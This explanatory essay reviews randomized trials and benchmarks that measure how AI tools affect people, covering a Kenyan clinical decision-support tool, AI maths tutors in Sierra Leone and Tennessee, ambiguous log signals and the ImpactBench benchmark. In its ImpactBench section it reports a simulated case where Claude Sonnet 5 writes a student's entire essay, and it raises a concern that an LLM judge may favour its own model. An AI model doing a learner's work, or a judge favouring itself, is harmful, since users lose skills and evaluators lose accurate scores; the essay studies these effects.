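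The tool mainly helps people recover from their own mistakes, and its timing turned out to be important. Penda first tried running it only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. Penda therefore made the tool run whenever the officer moves on from a key field, such as the diagnosis. A benchmark would score a warning the same whether it came in time or too late.

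*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a rollout to half of Penda's clinicians. The study included 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, and independent doctors looked for errors in the notes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, about a third of visits had a diagnostic error and over half had a treatment error.

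Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care, but patients' reports were less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. LLM judges also estimated a larger benefit than the doctors did. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% drop in treatment errors.

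The doctors judged care only from the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write more complete notes can make care look better even if it stays the same. Errors in history-taking, which depend heavily on what the clinician writes down, fell the most (by 32%). Another limitation is that most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

A randomized trial of nearly the same tool then followed patients for two weeks. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it. They randomized officers instead of patients because officers could apply what they learned from the tool to patients they treated without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family doctors,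 who did not know which group a patient was in, decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed which group did better because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it.

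The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. Preventing five per 1,000 would be worthwhile at a network with over 1,000 visits a day. But Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to confirm an effect of this size.

The notes improved again. With the tool, the odds of the expert panel agreeing more strongly that the diagnosis or treatment plan was appropriate were about 1.7 times as high. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied. Better notes may matter little to patients who would mostly recover anyway, or they may prevent too few failures for a trial of this size to detect.

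Serious harm is even harder to study. The trial recorded only 27 hospitalizations and six deaths, and detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer, Njeri, heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest and credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer him. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. Even if the tool changed that child's outcome, one such case would barely change an average over thousands of cases of cough and fever, and a missed heart defect might not cause trouble within 14 days.

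### Two trials of AI tutors

Schools are a convenient place to measure helpfulness because students take tests without the AI. Two randomized trials reported in 2026 both found gains, one much larger than the other.

The larger gain came from Sierra Leone, where Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which is meant to guide students toward an answer, in half their lessons. The teacher set the goals and opening questions, students worked in pairs, and the class then discussed what they learned. Test scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other classes, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The margin of error was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. According to the AEA RCT Registry, a public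 register of trials, 1,637 students took the final test.

Students who were already good at mathematics benefited most. Each standard deviation of starting skill raised the effect by 0.195. If the effect was 0.26 for an average student, it was about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found the smaller gain in a two-year study of 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly chose one or two grades in each school to use Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo in remedial mathematics sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Other studies suggest that the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without the tutor would have produced a similar gain.

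In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy founder Sal Khan prefers a larger figure from the trial, 0.14. It estimates the effect of a full year of active participation, while the smaller figures include students who left the remedial program as they improved. A district deciding whether to adopt the program needs the smaller figures. None of the figures separates the tutor's effect from that of the practice.

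The two trials differed in who started the conversation. In Sierra Leone the teacher built the lesson around Gemini, and 69% of students used it for at least the planned 12 hours. In Tennessee the students had to ask for help, and most rarely did. LA School Report describes another tutoring program that students used for two to five minutes a week instead of the planned two 30-minute sessions.

The alternatives to the tutor also differed. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, whereas the Tennessee control classes already had small-group teaching and other mathematics software. The same tutor could therefore be more helpful in one place than the other, even if its answers were no better there. The Sierra Leone trial also tested Gemini together with devices, pair work and structured lessons, so it can't show how well the lessons would have worked without Gemini.

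A tutor can harm students by doing their work for them. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

### Reading the logs

The Tennessee logs help explain the small gain. Nearly all students (96%) messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Counting users alone would therefore overstate their engagement. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and most of the others were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

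Companies often want logs to show whether the AI helped. Four signals are tempting, and each has at least two explanations:

- Rephrasing a question can mean that the reply was useless, or that it taught the user enough to ask something better.
- Abandoning a conversation can mean that the user gave up, or that the first reply was all they needed.
- Heavy editing can mean that the draft was poor, or that the user was careful.
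- Frequent undoing can mean that the AI makes many mistakes, or that people feel safe experimenting.

An absence of rephrasing, edits or undos is just as ambiguous, since people don't correct errors they haven't noticed. In Liu, Zhou and colleagues' study of chatbot users, those who kept fewer planted errors tended to edit the text they pasted. A company that treated few edits as a sign of success would have judged the chatbot more successful with the users who kept more errors.

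To validate a signal, researchers need an independent measure of what happened in the same sessions. Few studies have one, but the Kenyan trial makes it possible to check a related signal, whether people follow the AI's advice. For 1,000 red alerts, officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The expert panel rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, so a developer who saw only the log might wrongly conclude that much of it was bad.

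The panel also judged the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Even if that included all 195 cases of full compliance, at least 521 of the 805 decisions to ignore some or all of the advice were unjustified. (The panel worked from records, and an officer who had seen the patient may sometimes have known better.)

A trend in the logs can also be misleading. In the 2025 Penda study, the share of visits whose first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. Korom and colleagues suggest that the clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered red alerts, but the clinicians may also have learned what to type to avoid the warning. Checking the patients' outcomes, or the same clinicians' work with the tool switched off, would help tell these explanations apart.

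Good conversations also don't guarantee that students benefit equally. In Sierra Leone, 97.4% of messages were on topic, and Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2.1% of its messages. Weaker students were still gaining less, which these totals did not show. Google & Fab AI plan to link particular tutoring moves to learning outcomes in future trials. This would also show which signals in the logs are worth tracking.

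Privacy limits this kind of work, because linking a conversation to an exam result or a hospital visit requires a way to identify the person. A random code held by a separate team can link the records without using a name. In the Kenyan trial, Penda removed names, contact details and identity numbers before the model processed the notes. Outside researchers can't freely download the full records. Google used software to remove personal details from the students' conversations before analyzing them.

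Removing identifying details can also remove the context that evaluators need. Advice to rest at home may be fine in general but wrong for someone who lives alone three hours from a hospital, and in a small town those facts could identify the patient. Asking for consent helps, but the people who agree may not be typical. In Kenya this was a minor concern, since only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined, but people may be less willing to share years of private chats.

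### Two proposals for measuring effects on people

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, want evaluators to measure "utility", which they define as the change in what a person can do:

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}.$$

Here $C$ is a list of measures, such as the quality of someone's decisions and how much they remember later. Mondal and Bhardwaj keep the measures separate and report them for each kind of user, so that a gain for one group can't hide a loss for another. $C_{\text{before}}$ can be what the person could do before using the AI, or what they can do without it at the same point in time.

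A test without the AI after weeks or months of use is a useful addition. Someone can finish every task faster with an assistant while losing the ability to notice its mistakes, and a one-day trial would record only the faster work. The evaluation still needs a control group, because a Tennessee student's $C$ would have risen over the year anyway from ordinary lessons. Mondal and Bhardwaj's methods include a comparison with people working alone.

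Their evidence is weaker than their definition. They collected 28 cases in which a system did well on a benchmark or similar measure but disappointed in use. Several, such as a hospital program that missed 67% of sepsis cases, involve no generative AI, and some rest on concerns about what might happen. Because they looked for failures, their cases show how benchmarks can mislead but not how often. Their main example, a coding assistant that helps senior engineers and harms junior ones, is hypothetical, and so are its numbers.

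*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), presents a cheaper method that scores how models behave in simulated conversations of up to six turns. Its 809 criteria describe behavior that experts or earlier benchmarks consider good or bad for users. Despite its name, ImpactBench doesn't measure effects on people. In one conversation, a simulated student under deadline pressure asks for help with a psychology paper, and Claude Sonnet 5 ends up writing the whole essay.

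Across ten models and 48,540 conversations, the models showed the desired behavior 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful behavior 53.1% of the time. They did worst on learning and skill development, at 45.9% and 16.3%. The simulated users deliberately pushed the models to fail, so these aren't the rates in ordinary use.

The conversations were judged by GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the ten language models tested. Luna and a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, came first and second overall, which again raises the concern of self-preference. The judge agreed with the majority of human experts 83.3% of the time, but the experts' overlapping reviews covered only four of the 809 criteria. On one of the 26 component benchmarks, every model failed every test of avoiding harm. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that result needs an audit before anyone blames the models.

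The ImpactBench paper states that passing a test of supporting users' independence doesn't show that users become more independent. The public website is easier to misread, because it gives each model a "nutrition label" with a grade for "Overall Impact". Khanmigo withholds answers and asks guiding questions, so it would presumably do well on many of the learning criteria, yet most Tennessee students rarely used it. ImpactBench can identify behavior that deserves a trial, such as writing a student's essay, but the trial is still needed to measure how that behavior affects users.

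### Are trials too slow?

Developers replace models every few months, so a trial's results may describe a model that nobody uses anymore. METR's slowdown result was soon outdated, and Agweyu and colleagues call their own findings a "temporal benchmark" for this reason.

Collecting the data needn't take long. The Kenyan team enrolled its patients in 12 weeks, but *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper almost 11 months later. In Sierra Leone, the lessons took nine weeks and data collection ended on 10 December 2025, but Ghahramani (2026) announced the results the following June, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. Publishing a short report within weeks, and the full analysis later, would remove much of the delay.

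A trial can also test a product instead of a fixed model. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro during the Sierra Leone trial, and the classes used the new version. As a result, we can't tell how much each model contributed, but a school buying the product will get updates too. Findings about people may last longer than findings about models. Khan Academy has since redesigned its site so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice, because students weren't seeking its help. A more accurate model wouldn't necessarily have solved that problem.

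Between trials, developers can use inexpensive tests if they have calibrated them against real results, as Mondal and Bhardwaj propose. The Oxford trial shows why calibration takes more than one comparison. Simulated patients chose the right course of action about 57% of the time and real people about 44%, so a developer might subtract 13 points from every later simulated score. The developer would then predict a real score of 54% for a new model that scored 67% in simulation. But when simulated patients did 10 points better on one medical case than another, real people did only 2 to 3 points better. If the new model's 10-point gain shrank as much, its real score would be only 46% or 47%.

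Testing several versions with people would show which prediction is closer. With 400 people per version, the margin of error is about 5 points, so five versions would take 2,000 people, fewer than the single trial calculated above. The versions should include a deliberately weak model, because a wide range of scores makes it easier to see how simulated gains translate into real ones. Five results give only a rough estimate of that relationship, and it may not hold for a new kind of product or user. A developer would need to test with new people from time to time, and sooner if the simulated test suddenly shows a large improvement.
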